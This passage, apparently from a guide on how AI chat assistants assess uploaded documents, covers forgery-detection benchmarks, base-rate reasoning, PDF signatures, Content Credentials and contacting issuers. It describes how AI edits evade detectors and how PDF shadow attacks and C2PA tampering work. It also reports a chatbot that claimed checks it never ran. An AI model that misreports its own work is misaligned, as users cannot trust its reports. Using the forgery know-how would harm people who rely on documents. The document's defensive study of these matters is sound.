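| Laboratory report | Had the patient eaten before the test? | The result would be abnormal only if the patient had fasted |
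| Laboratory report | What was the previous result, and when? | A recent change would alter the advice |
| Watch or home-device data | What device or method produced the number, and has it changed? | The conclusion depends on an estimate or a trend |
| Lease or other contract | Have you signed or agreed to anything else about this, before or since? | A change could affect the term in question |
| Lease or other contract | Which state's or country's law applies? | The contract doesn't settle it, and the answer varies by place |
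| Law, policy or medical guidance | What date does your question concern? | The rule has changed, and either version could apply |
| Bank statement | Have any payments gone in or out since the closing date? | The user wants to know how much money is available now |

If a tenant uploads a lease with a Florida address, the assistant can look up the state's law without asking. It should still ask whether the tenant has signed anything else about the lease, because a later amendment could change the rent, the end date or the terms for leaving early.

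## Looking for signs of alteration

Suppose the tenant decides to sublet instead of ending the lease early. An applicant emails her a pay stub and two bank statements, and she asks an assistant whether this person can afford $1,250 a month. The files may be complete, current and correctly read, but the answer will be wrong if someone has altered them to show a higher salary or balance.

Such edits no longer take much skill. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *AIForge-Doc* that an AI image editor can replace one number in a photographed document in under a second, for about a cent, while matching the surrounding font and paper.

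### What a chat assistant can inspect

Evidence of alteration can come from the look of the page, the structure of the file or the content of the document.

Visual traces are marks that editing leaves in the image of a page. Pasted text may have sharper edges than the text beside it, or a different pattern of noise, the fine speckle that a camera or scanner adds. Specialist forgery detectors measure traces too faint for people to see. A chat assistant is poorly suited to this because it may receive a shrunken copy of the image. Vision models also divide an image into small squares before interpreting it. In Qwen2.5-VL each square is 28 pixels wide, so a changed digit may occupy only one or two squares.

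File structure and metadata record how someone made and changed a file. A PDF may name the program that last saved it, or keep remnants of an earlier version. In one set of forged pay stubs, the bookmarks still contained the real employee's name. An assistant can find such remnants only if it has the original file and can run software on it, because text extraction usually discards them. A screenshot of a bank statement has the screenshot's metadata, not the original statement's.

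Metadata is also easy to lose. The Decoder reports that images made by GPT-4o carry a hidden label identifying them as AI-generated, but that reading it takes a special tool and users might be able to remove it. Finding the label is therefore much stronger evidence than not finding it. An unexpected editing program or date is even weaker evidence, since the applicant may only have merged two PDFs. A valid digital signature can show that a file hasn't changed since signing, but most uploads don't have one.

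Contradictions in the content include a total that doesn't match its line items and an account number that changes between pages. A chat assistant can look for these using only the words and numbers, provided it has read them correctly.

### Why forgery detectors mark the wrong areas

*DocForge-Bench* (Zhao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 published detectors on eight collections of altered receipts, identity cards and other images containing text. Half of the detectors were designed for documents and half for images in general. The researchers used each one as released, without further training, as most people who downloaded it would.

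These detectors give every pixel a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and normally mark a pixel as altered if it scores at least 0.5. Zhao and colleagues measured how well the scores rank pixels using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen altered pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen unaltered one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. They scored the marks with F1, which AbsenceBench also used for missing lines. F1 is lower when a detector misses altered pixels or marks unaltered ones.

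Many detectors were good at ranking pixels by how likely they were to have been altered, but bad at marking which ones had been. On one collection of receipts, a detector called FFDN had an AUC of 0.904 for ranking but an F1 of only 0.043 for marking.

Both can be true because the edits are small. In photo collections, the altered area usually covers 10% to 30% of the image. In the document collections for which the researchers give figures, the typical share was between 0.27% and 4.17%.

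Suppose someone has altered 2,700 pixels (0.27%) of a one-million-pixel page, and a detector marks 100,000 pixels, including all 2,700. The detector's AUC is at least 0.90, because it ranks every altered pixel above the 900,000 it left unmarked. But only 2.7% of the marked pixels are altered, and the F1 is about 0.05. Someone looking at the result would see a tenth of the page marked and couldn't tell which number on the page to question.

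Zhao and colleagues also argue that scores shift downward on unfamiliar documents. The altered pixels still rank highest, but nearly all scores fall below 0.5, so the detector marks almost nothing. The paper treats this as part of the same problem as marking too much, but correcting it requires lowering the threshold instead of raising it.

In either case, someone can calibrate the detector by using a few documents whose altered areas are already known to choose a better threshold. The researchers tried this on eight combinations of detector and collection. In one, the F1 score of the detector PSCC-Net rose from 0.104 to 0.255 with ten images and to 0.319 with 200, so ten images gave about 70% of the improvement that 200 did.

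According to the paper's abstract, ten images recover 39–55% of the gap between the default F1 and the best possible F1, which would require the ideal threshold for each image. In the detailed results, the 55% comes from using 200 images. By the same calculation, ten images recovered about 39% of the gap in that pairing. Most of the pairings looked correctable. Calibration made the results worse in the two pairings that the researchers included as controls.

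Calibration can't fix a detector that ranks pixels badly, and five of the 14 had an average AUC below 0.70. Training on documents didn't reliably help. The DocTamper detector had an F1 of 0.914 on new images from the collection it was trained on, but 0.045 on the receipts where FFDN failed. The pixel scores come only from altered images, so they don't show how often a detector would mark part of an unaltered page.

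The study's corresponding author works at Scam AI, a company that builds forgery detectors. Evidence that existing detectors fail could help the company sell its own, but anyone can rerun the study's tests.

### Single numbers changed by AI

The collections in *DocForge-Bench* mostly contain documents edited with older methods. AI editing can remove the sharp boundaries that many document detectors rely on, according to *Beyond Natural Images* (2026). *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of identity-document forgery, says that faint traces may remain in the noise, but that good reprinting and lamination can suppress some of them.

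For *AIForge-Doc*, Wu and colleagues, including a Scam AI researcher, changed one number in each of 4,061 receipts and forms. They gave an AI editor a small area around the number, asked it to write a new value in the same style, and pasted only the altered field back into the original. The edit typically covered 0.9% of the image.

They then tested three detectors on 812 of the altered documents and the 812 originals. TruFor, a general forgery detector, had an AUC of 0.751, meaning it had about a 75% chance of giving an altered document a higher suspicion score than an unaltered one. The DocTamper detector had an AUC of 0.563, and GPT-4o had 0.509, which is no better than guessing.

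Many of these edits didn't contradict anything else in the document. In the largest group of documents, the researchers mostly changed telephone numbers and digits in addresses, and a changed telephone number can look as plausible as the original. A changed price or total should conflict with the rest of a receipt, but the researchers asked GPT-4o only whether someone had digitally altered a number and didn't ask it to add up the items. The result is good evidence that GPT-4o couldn't see the edits, but weaker evidence about whether it could have found them by calculation.

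### General models as forgery detectors

*Can Multi-Modal (Reasoning) LLMs Detect Document Manipulation?* (Liang, Zewde and colleagues, 2025), another study with Scam AI authors, had earlier tested general models on real receipts that people had altered with ordinary editing software. OpenAI's o1 did best, with an AUC of 0.71. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.63, and several models were at or near 0.5.

The study reports that o1 correctly classified 84% of the receipts it judged, with 2 false alarms and 29 missed forgeries. *DocForge-Bench* counts 35 forgeries among the same 218 receipts, so o1 caught at most six. A program that called every receipt genuine would also have been right about 84% of the time.

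When o1 did catch a forgery, it often relied on wrong totals, the wrong tax rate for the date, or a merchant's name that differed between the top and bottom of the receipt. It sometimes gave too much weight to sums that added up and overlooked other warning signs. Its false alarms came from harmless discrepancies, such as small rounding differences or a mismatch between the addresses of a shop and its head office.

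Vidit, Korshunov and colleagues at the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland got a much better result from GPT-4o in *Detecting Text Manipulation in Images using Vision Language Models* (2025). They used photographs and scans of invented identity cards, half of them with altered text. GPT-4o's F1 score, averaged across altered and unaltered cards, was 0.85 with high-resolution images and 0.62 with low-resolution ones. TruFor scored 0.71 at its higher resolution, and two vision models trained to detect image manipulation scored 0.51 and 0.34.

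This was the same version of GPT-4o that did no better than chance on *AIForge-Doc*. The altered text on the identity cards often had jagged edges, while Wu and colleagues threw out any edit that looked wrong to them. The prompts also differed, and Vidit and colleagues found that more detailed prompts helped. How well a model spots edits may therefore depend as much on the forger's tools as on the model.

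Those tools have kept improving. *When the Forger Is the Judge* (2026), also by Scam AI researchers and others, tested more than 3,000 documents altered with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. People identified the fakes 50.1% of the time, and AI models couldn't reliably spot them either, according to ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can't Detect Them, Researchers Warn*.

### Receipts generated from scratch

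An AI model that invents a whole document has more chances to make a mistake than one that changes a single number. For *GPT4o-Receipt*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write the text of receipts and an OpenAI image model turn that text into realistic photographs. The image model draws digits as shapes and does no arithmetic, so the printed totals were often wrong. The researchers, several of them from Scam AI, mixed 935 of these receipts with 300 real ones and asked five models to identify the AI-generated ones.

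| Judge | AI-generated receipts flagged | Real receipts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.2% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.7% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 53.0% | 5.7% |
| Grok 4 | 99.9% | 90.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| People, judging appearance only | 77.0% | 12.0% |

The model the paper calls Claude Sonnet 4 was probably Sonnet 4.6, based on the identifier the paper lists. Grok 4 labeled almost everything fake, so it caught nearly every fake.

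The 30 human judges' realism scores separated fake receipts from real ones more widely than any model's did. The researchers counted a receipt as flagged if it scored 3 or less out of 5. But the judges spent a median of 14 seconds on each image and were told to judge only how it looked, so they had no reason to check the sums. The comparison shows what people miss when they judge appearance alone, and is weak evidence of how well an accountant would do by checking the sums.

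Claude reported a wrong sum in 97.2% of the fake receipts and Gemini in 85.9%. These are the models' own reports, and a reported error isn't always real. Grok reported wrong sums in 96.0% of the fakes, but it also rejected nine out of ten real receipts.

A forger could correct the arithmetic before using the receipt. To estimate the effect, Zhang and colleagues discarded every detection that rested on arithmetic alone. Claude's F1 fell from 0.975 to 0.918 and Gemini's from 0.890 to 0.840. They call this performance surprisingly resilient, but about three-quarters of the receipts were fake, so labeling every receipt fake would earn an F1 of 0.862. A careful forger would also remove the cruder remaining clues, such as an address in "Anytown, USA".

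Generated identity documents have visible weaknesses too. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* reports unstable lettering, overly smooth textures and poor imitations of security features, and suggests that people may overestimate the risk. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, quotes one practitioner who has yet to see an AI-generated receipt "that would genuinely fool me", though a practitioner who had been fooled would not know it.

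### Combining detectors with language models

Forgery detectors measure faint traces but are poor at interpreting what a document means, while language models have the opposite strengths. In *From Sharp Eyes to Expert Mind*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to combine the two by giving a language model a detector's findings, but the combination did no better than the detector alone. They suggest that the language model mostly inherits the detector's abilities, including its trouble with unfamiliar documents.

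Ordinary training on examples of forgery did even worse. Lin and colleagues say this is because the altered area covers too few of the squares the model divides the page into, and because the model's earlier training taught it to recognize what an image means, which rarely depends on noise or compression.

The researchers address these problems in turn. They first train the model to locate small pieces of text precisely. They then train its early layers to represent the image much as a detector does internally, and discard the detector after training. In their tests, the resulting model outperformed both the detector and the combined system, including on unfamiliar kinds of document. A company that wants its assistant to detect alterations may therefore have to retrain the model, which is much harder than adding a tool.

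Another approach tries to make the model's explanations more trustworthy. *Agentic Tool-Augmented Reasoning for Explainable Image Forgery Detection* (2026) describes a model that can use 22 forensic tools and is rewarded during training for citing evidence it hasn't made up. It still made up evidence in 7.2% of its correct detections, compared with 34.8% for general-purpose models.

The second figure matters more for a chat assistant. If the assistant tells the tenant that the salary on a pay stub is in a slightly different font, the difference may not exist, even if the salary is false. She would have trouble checking a claim about a font, but could easily check whether two account numbers differ.

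### Underwriters and altered loan documents

In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested people experienced in reviewing financial documents for lenders. AI agents made 134 forged files from one person's 47 genuine PDFs, which included bank statements, pay stubs and tax forms. The agents replaced the person's name, address and account numbers with those of three invented loan applicants, but left the amounts, dates and balances unchanged.

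The editing left some contradictions, such as an account number that differed between two parts of a statement, and the researchers knowingly kept them. Three underwriters or loan processors then each reviewed one applicant's files. They knew the work was for research but didn't know the files were forged.

The reviewers returned 132 judgments, of which 115 were "clear". Ren and colleagues compared the reviewers' concerns with the original files and found that only 14 judgments, or 10.6%, identified something the editing had caused. All 14 involved mismatched identifiers, and none of the comments on appearance identified a real edit.

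| Contradiction in the identifiers | Judgments | Judgments that identified it |
|---|---|---|
| Within one file | 23 | 9 (39%) |
| Only between files | 78 | 5 (6%) |
| None found | 31 | 0 |

In seven of the 14, the reviewer also thought that transactions looked cropped or backgrounds looked inconsistent, but the genuine statements looked the same. Reviewers suspected three other files only because of genuine features, such as a brokerage account with a balance of zero. Nobody mentioned that the pay stubs' bookmarks still contained the real holder's name, though the reviewers' software may not have displayed bookmarks.

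Three reviewers are far too few to estimate how well the profession does, and each saw a different set of files. The study included no genuine files, so it can't give a false-alarm rate. The reviewers earned $25 or $30 for a task advertised as taking one to three hours, and nobody recorded how long they spent. A real lender might also confirm the documents with the bank or employer. The forgers left the amounts alone, so the reviewers had no false totals to find.

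The authors work for Scam AI, and the first author alone decided which concerns counted as correct. The results still suggest that an assistant could help by checking files against each other, since reviewers missed most of the contradictions between files and software can compare every account number in a folder. These checks could also flag honest applicants who have several accounts or have recently moved, and the number of such false alarms is unknown.

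### What a flag is worth

A false alarm matters more when few files are altered. Suppose that an assistant catches 70% of altered files and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. The chance that a flagged file is altered also depends on the base rate, the share of all files that are altered. Bayes' rule combines the three:

P(altered | flagged) = (catch rate × base rate) / [catch rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)]

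With a base rate of 2%, this gives 0.014 / (0.014 + 0.049), or 22%. Counting files makes it easier to follow:

| Out of 1,000 files | 2% altered | 20% altered |
|---|---|---|
| Altered files flagged | 14 | 140 |
| Sound files flagged | 49 | 40 |
| Chance that a flagged file is altered | 22% | 78% |
| Altered files not flagged | 6 | 60 |
| Chance that an unflagged file is altered | 0.6% | 7.3% |

At the lower base rate, more than three out of four flagged files are sound. An assistant that called every flagged document forged would usually accuse someone wrongly. At the higher rate it would usually be right, but it would still accuse 40 honest people for every 140 forgeries it caught.

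A test that contains many fakes can make a model look more reliable than it would be where fakes are rare. In the test on generated receipts, 98% of the receipts that Claude flagged were fake. If only 2% of receipts were fake, and Claude still caught the same share of fakes and wrongly flagged the same share of real receipts, that figure would fall to 22%. For Gemini, which caught fewer fakes but raised fewer false alarms, it would be 42%.

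An assistant rarely knows the base rate of altered documents. It is probably low for lab results that people upload to ask about their own health, since they have little reason to fake them, and higher for documents that strangers send to get a loan or an apartment. The 70% and 5% are only illustrative, and nobody has measured such rates for ordinary uploads to a chat assistant.

The last row of the table is less reassuring than it looks because it is based on a 70% catch rate. If someone has skilfully edited a telephone number, the assistant may be no more likely to flag that file than an unaltered one. In that case, the absence of a flag doesn't change the risk that the file was altered.

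### Checking the applicant's documents

An assistant should spend most of its effort looking for contradictions, which it can find and the user can confirm. For the pay stub and bank statements, it should start with the arithmetic. Gross pay minus deductions should equal net pay, and the balance check that catches misread digits can also catch altered ones. An applicant who raises one deposit from $1,900 to $2,900 also has to raise every later balance on the statement and the next month's opening balance by $1,000, and may miss one in a hurry.

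An assistant that can run code should use it for arithmetic. *Generation of Programmatic Rules for Document Forgery Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) explores a similar method, in which language models write plausibility checks as Python programs. A program applies a check the same way to every file, and the user or developer can see what it tested.

The assistant should then list every name, address, account number, employer and date, along with the page where each appears, and compare them within each file and across all of them. As with a total that doesn't add up, it should reread both values before it reports a mismatch. Most mismatches also have possible innocent explanations:

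| Check | Possible discrepancy | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Totals | The items on a receipt don't add up to the subtotal | A discount appears elsewhere, or the shop rounds each item |
| Account number within a file | Page 1 and page 3 show different last digits | The statement covers two accounts |
| Account number across files | The pay went to an account other than the one on the statement | The applicant has two accounts |
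| Name or address | The pay stub and statement show different addresses | The applicant moved and told only the bank |
| Dates | The payment date falls before the end of the pay period | The employer pays in advance |

The assistant should report the discrepancy without accusing anyone. It might tell the tenant, "The pay stub says the June 13 payment went to an account ending in 4471, but both bank statements are for an account ending in 4417. The applicant may have two accounts, or one of the numbers may be wrong. You could ask which account receives the pay." The tenant can check both numbers in a few seconds, and an honest applicant can easily answer the question.

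*SEED* (2026) describes a report format for forgery detection that gives a location and a reason for each anomaly. An assistant could usefully do the same, but it shouldn't copy the format's overall verdict or risk score. The sample report labels a 5:00 a.m. meeting time "Logical Fraud," partly because businesses rarely meet that early. An odd time may be worth mentioning, but it isn't evidence of fraud.

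If the assistant notices something odd about a document's appearance, it can say where the oddity is and that it is weak evidence of alteration. Finding a contradiction as well shouldn't lead it to describe the visual clue more confidently. The reviewers who correctly spotted mismatched account numbers were wrong about the backgrounds on the same statements.

When everything matches, the tenant may ask whether the documents are genuine. The assistant can answer, "The totals add up and the names and account numbers agree, but that doesn't show that the bank issued these statements or that nobody has changed them." A careful forger can make every number agree and copy the layout of a real statement, which may be the most convincing part of the forgery.

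## Verifying where a document came from

The tenant can't tell from matching names and totals whether the bank issued the applicant's statements. She needs either something a forger can't produce, such as the bank's digital signature, or information that reaches her without passing through the applicant.

### How a digital signature works on a PDF

A digital signature is data stored inside the file, unlike the image of a handwritten signature on many contracts, which anyone can copy and paste. Suppose the applicant's bank signs its statements digitally.

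The bank's software first computes a hash, a number of fixed length that depends on every byte of the part it is signing. Changing a deposit from $1,900 to $2,900 produces a completely different hash. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

The software then combines the hash with the bank's private key, a secret number that only the bank holds. The result is the signature. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, which the bank gives out freely. In RSA, a widely used method, the two calculations are essentially:

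signature = hashᵈ mod n

hash = signatureᵉ mod n

Here d is the private key, e and n make up the public key, and "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. With toy values of n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, a hash of 4 gives 4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16, so the signature is 16. To check it, the tenant's software calculates 16³ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4, the original hash. If someone has edited the statement and its hash is now 5, it doesn't match the 4 recovered from the signature. A forger could work out d by factoring 33 into 3 × 11, so real keys often use an n with more than 600 digits.

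The calculation shows that the holder of the private key signed this file, but not who the holder is. To identify itself, the bank attaches a certificate that links its name to its public key. A certificate authority, an organization that checks the identity of key holders, signs the certificate. A higher authority may sign that organization's own certificate. The chain has to end at an authority that the checking software, called a validator, already trusts.

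In the validator of the Swiss federal government's IT office (BIT, 2025), the user's computer extracts the signature and calculates the document's hash. A server then recovers the signed hash with the public key, compares the two hashes and checks the certificate chain. Validators may also check whether the issuing authority had revoked the certificate, as it should if someone steals the private key.

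The European standards for digital signatures allow three validation results, according to *PKI And Digital Signature. Part III* (2020). "Total-passed" means that every check succeeded. "Total-failed" can mean that the file has changed, that the certificate was invalid at the time of signing, or that the signature doesn't follow the standard closely enough to check. "Indeterminate" means that the validator couldn't reach a conclusion.

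An indeterminate result from a signature check can depend on which authorities the validator trusts, so it isn't a sign of forgery. Verdocs, an electronic signature company, tells customers to check its PDFs in Adobe's desktop software rather than on the European Commission's validation site, because its certificate is trusted through Adobe's list.

A pass supports two findings that Adobe's *Validating digital signatures* treats separately: that the signer's certificate is trustworthy and that the signed content hasn't changed. The tenant should still read the signer's name, because a fraudster could get a real certificate for a company with a name much like the bank's, and a statement signed with it would pass. Even a signature from the right bank doesn't show that the statement is the latest one or that the applicant has no other account with a large overdraft.

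### When a valid signature covers less than the page shows

The PDF format lets people add to a file after someone has signed it. The additions, called incremental updates, go at the end and leave the signed bytes unchanged, so the signature can remain valid. This is useful when a second person needs to sign a contract. IDM's *Attacks on PDF certification, and what you can do about them* explains that an author can also use a certification signature, which must be the first signature in the file and states which later changes are allowed.

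An update can also change what the reader sees. In 2019, researchers showed that many PDF viewers failed to warn users about malicious updates. Vendors fixed those flaws, but *Shadow Attacks* (Mainka, Mladenov and Rohlmann, 2021) introduced another attack. One party prepares a contract with hidden content, and the other signs it after reading only the visible text. The first party then reveals the hidden content with an update that the viewing software treats as harmless. The attack worked on 16 of the 29 viewers tested, including Adobe's.

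Mainka and colleagues reported the flaws to the companies before publishing, so the count is a poor guide to current software. The attacker also needs access to the file before it is signed. That is a real risk with a contract that one side drafts and the other signs, but a much smaller one with a bank statement, because the bank writes and signs it before the applicant receives it.

Adobe has a separate status for "Unsigned changes after this signature". An assistant should pass on this warning even if the signature is valid. Because updates are added to the end of the file, software can usually recover the version the signer approved and compare it with the one on screen.

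### Content Credentials

Content Credentials apply the same cryptography to a file's history. A camera or editing program attaches a signed record, called a manifest, of how it made or changed the file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes the standard. Microsoft's report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) focuses on images, audio and video, but notes that the standard also works with PDFs and Office documents.

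A valid credential shows who signed the record and that nobody has changed it since. Young and colleagues stress that it doesn't prove the content is true, which is notable because Microsoft co-founded the coalition. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that a signature also can't reveal events that nobody recorded. If the applicant prints a doctored pay stub and photographs it with a camera that signs its pictures, the credential will correctly show that the photograph is unedited.

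The standard also fails to meet its own security goals, according to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026). The researchers replaced the timestamp on a signed image, and validators displayed the new date without a warning. They were also able to change the GPS location in a photograph from a Google Pixel 10 Pro, because the standard allows some parts of a file to be left out of the signature.

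Validators can also disagree. In one demonstration, a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon later revoked the camera's certificate. Months afterward, one validator still marked the signature as valid and another marked it as invalid, but neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

Genuine files can also fail verification. An image from an Arizona government pilot passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. Expired certificates cause some of these failures. Google Cloud's *Content Credentials* says that any edit with a program that doesn't support the standard makes validation fail, so even cropping a thumb out of a photograph could cause a failure. An assistant should therefore describe a failed check as unexplained until it knows the cause.

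Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on Content Credentials for financial disclosures or legal evidence yet. The Pixel 10 Pro and the January 2026 version of the standard incorporated some of their suggestions, but the April version addressed none of their remaining concerns.

### Signed health records and digital wallets

A SMART Health Card stores a health record, such as a vaccination or test result, in a QR code. The clinic or laboratory that issues the card digitally signs the record together with the patient's name and date of birth. An app reads the code, gets the issuer's public key from the issuer's web address and checks the signature. Since anyone can create a pair of keys, the app also needs a list of issuers to trust.

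The signature is part of the visible code, so it survives printing and screenshots. That also makes the card easy to pass around, so whoever checks it has to compare the name with an identity document. A valid card can still hold a result too old to rely on.

Verifiable credentials extend the idea to other claims, such as holding a degree or a driving license. The issuer signs the credential, and the holder keeps it in a wallet app and presents it when asked. *Self-Sovereign Identity and eIDAS 2.0* (2026) describes how the recipient can check the signature against the issuer's records and revocation lists. Trust in a paper document, by contrast, depends largely on how hard it is to forge.

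Revocation lists help show whether a document is current, but only if the issuer maintains them and the recipient checks them. *Certifying Digitally Issued Diplomas* (2025) defines a diploma's validity "as of a (sufficiently recent) moment in time" and requires the holder to present every later update along with the original. Withdrawing a document doesn't revoke the certificate used to sign it, so a bank's certificate may still be valid after a loan agreement signed with it has been replaced.

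Many verifiable credentials allow selective disclosure, which lets the holder reveal some fields and hide the rest. In one common method, the issuer adds a random value to each field, hashes each one separately and signs the list of hashes. To prove that she is over 18, the holder reveals only the "over 18" field and its random value. The recipient hashes them together and checks that the result is in the signed list. Without the random values, someone could discover a hidden date of birth by hashing every possible date until one matched.

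This protects privacy and differs from misleading someone by omission, because the recipient normally asks for particular fields and can see whether they were provided. If the tenant asks for an applicant's salary, she doesn't need to see a home address or tax number. If the holder chose the fields instead, they could mislead the recipient, for example by revealing the salary and hiding that the job ends next month, and the signature would still be valid.

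Few people can use such a wallet yet. The EU requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by December 24, 2026, but only three of the 27 had done so by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). A wallet company's tracker, *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption*, still listed three on October 26, along with eight public pilots in and outside the EU. Germany plans to launch its wallet on January 2, 2027. In early December, a Latvian official said almost no country would meet the deadline, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026), and the European Commission was still working on certification requirements.

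### Why a missing signature means little

Most genuine documents arrive unsigned because many issuers don't sign them and everyday handling removes signatures from the rest. A screenshot or printout doesn't include the signed data. Re-saving a PDF in another program may rewrite its bytes, which breaks the signature, or remove the signature. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls Content Credentials "silent when absent" and reports that screenshots, re-encoding and most upload paths also strip them.

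Suppose 200 of 1,000 bank statements from strangers are altered, and none of the altered ones has a valid signature from the bank. If only 5% of the 800 genuine statements still have their signatures, 760 genuine statements are unsigned. The chance that an unsigned statement is altered is then 200 out of 960, or 21%, barely more than the 20% chance before checking for a signature. If 95% of the genuine statements kept their signatures, only 40 would be unsigned, and the chance would be 200 out of 240, or 83%.

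A missing signature is therefore informative only when the assistant knows that this bank signs every statement and that the applicant sent the original download. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) similarly argues that treating missing Content Credentials as suspicious would make sense only if nearly everyone attached them and most websites preserved them. Until then, an assistant can ask for the original file, but it shouldn't count a screenshot against the sender.

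### Metadata as evidence of origin

If a document has no signature, an assistant may still have its metadata, such as the name of the program that made a PDF. Anyone can edit metadata, and even unedited metadata is hard to interpret without knowing what is normal for the issuer. For example, a modification date may appear in every file from one bank and in none from another.

French telemedicine companies issue sick-leave certificates as PDFs, mostly unsigned, and forgers edit the dates. El Jakani, Rhazi and colleagues (2026) built a tool to detect these forgeries, described in *TrustPaper for forged PDF with Issuer Fingerprints*. The tool uses genuine certificates to learn an issuer's usual pattern, including the software name, the fonts, the number of saved revisions and the web address in the QR code. It then compares a new file with that pattern.

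The researchers invented two issuers, made 60 genuine test certificates, and forged each one in six ways. The tool flagged all 300 forgeries made with five of the methods and none of the genuine certificates. It missed all 60 made with the sixth method, which changed the date using a font already on the page and restored the original metadata. Without the issuer's pattern, the same checks gave every file, genuine or forged, the same "suspicious" score.

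The perfect scores are limited evidence because every certificate forged by a given method got the same result, so the 300 successes amount to five methods tried on two invented issuers. The researchers say the test doesn't estimate real-world rates. The comparison with and without the pattern is more useful because it shows why a chat assistant can conclude so little from an unfamiliar program name.

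A chat assistant rarely has a set of genuine statements from the applicant's bank. If the tenant uses the same bank, she could upload a statement she downloaded herself, but a single example can't show how much the bank's files normally vary.

### What assistants check on upload

Google's Gemini can read some provenance signals in an ordinary chat. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a user can upload an image, video or audio file and ask whether it is AI-generated. Gemini then looks for Content Credentials and for SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools add to their output. It accepts credentials only from recent versions of the Content Credentials standard and can't read credentials stored separately from the file. The check doesn't support PDFs.

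OpenAI directs people to a separate web page, which does accept PDFs. The page checks for OpenAI's signals, including the Content Credentials in PDFs exported from supported OpenAI tools. It might reveal that a pay stub came from ChatGPT if the applicant sent the original export. It can't show whether ChatGPT invented the pay stub or only reformatted a real one. If it finds nothing, the file could still come from another company's AI, or from OpenAI's with the signals removed.

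Neither company's help page describes checking a bank's digital signature on an uploaded PDF. An assistant that can run code on the original file could do the cryptographic calculation, but it would also need a list of trusted certificate authorities and usually a connection to check for revoked certificates. Even some specialized tools ignore digital signatures, including the forgery-detection system in *Generation of Programmatic Rules for Document Forgery Detection Using Large Language Models*, which works from scans of printed documents.

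An assistant can also report checks that it never ran. CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) describes a test in which the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave seven chatbots ten real news photographs and asked where each came from. Only 14 of 280 answers correctly gave the location, date and photographer. Every chatbot called at least one of the photographs AI-generated. Microsoft's Copilot said it had used three image search engines, consulted US copyright records and extracted metadata from a screenshot that had none. It then attributed a picture of an earthquake in Myanmar to "John Smith" in Moscow.

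Chatbots can also mistake AI-generated images for real ones. When Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about an AI-generated picture of an airplane window, most said it was real.

The models the Tow Center tested date from 2025, so newer ones may do better than the best of them, GPT-5, which got just over a quarter of the photographs right. But published news photographs are in one way easier to trace than the applicant's bank statement, because credited copies exist online and no search will find a public copy of the statement. An assistant that reports a signature or metadata check should show the output of the tool that ran it, including any signer's name. If it had no such tool, it should say that it didn't check.

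### Going to the issuer

The most reliable way to confirm a document is usually to get the information from the issuer again. This can be easy when the document is the user's own. For example, a patient with a screenshot of a test result can log in to the hospital's website and download the full report. To check an applicant's documents, the tenant could use an income-verification service that, with the applicant's permission, retrieves pay and deposits directly from the payroll company or bank. As with a connected health record, the data doesn't pass through the applicant, although the applicant may still choose which account to connect.

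Public registers can confirm some facts related to a document, such as whether an employer exists, whether a doctor holds a license or who owns a house. An assistant with web search can often look these up. But a forger can easily put a real company's name on a false pay stub, so finding the employer in a register doesn't show that the person named on it works there.

The tenant can also contact the employer, but shouldn't use the phone number on the pay stub, which could belong to the applicant's friend. Links and QR codes in a document can be faked too. In one forgery, El Jakani and colleagues replaced the certificate's QR code with one that led to a different website, where a forger could display a convincing confirmation. The assistant should find the employer's number or the issuer's website independently, and compare any web address in the document with the real one before the tenant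 clicks. If a small company's only trace online is its own website, the assistant should also look for the company in the business register, because a forger could have built the website.

Even a genuine employer may confirm only that the applicant works there and when they started, and a bank generally needs its customer's consent to say anything. The assistant can draft a narrow question, such as whether the pay stub dated June 13 shows the correct gross pay. It can also suggest that the tenant ask the applicant for permission first.

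| Signal or route | What it supports | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signature on a PDF | The named signer approved the signed part, which hasn't changed since | Later additions change the view; a similar name fools the reader; the validator doesn't recognize the authority |
| Content Credentials | A named company or device signed this account of the file's history | Screenshots remove them; validators disagree; some parts of the file have no protection |
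| SMART Health Card | The issuer signed this result for the person named | Someone else presents it; the result is old |
| Verifiable credential | The issuer made this claim and, if the recipient checks, hasn't revoked it | The issuer is slow to revoke; the holder hides a field that matters; few people have a wallet |
| Unsigned metadata | The file fits, or doesn't fit, the issuer's usual pattern | Anyone can edit it; the assistant rarely knows the pattern |
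| Direct retrieval | The issuer's records contained this information at the time of the request | The records are wrong; the person connects only one of several accounts |
| Public register | The organization, license or ownership exists on record | A forger borrows a real name; the entry is out of date |
| Contact through independently found details | The issuer confirms the particular facts in question | The issuer declines to answer; the contact details lead to a fake website |

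## Allowing for documents chosen to favour one side

Even if the bank and the employer confirm that the applicant's two statements and pay stub are genuine, the tenant still has only the documents the applicant chose to send. If the applicant has a second account with a large overdraft, those documents may not show it.

Selective disclosure means showing some genuine documents and withholding others. It is hard to detect because every document shown can be unaltered and complete. A missing account may leave no trace in the remaining documents, unlike a missing page in a lease or a hidden field in a digital credential.

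### Innocent reasons for leaving documents out

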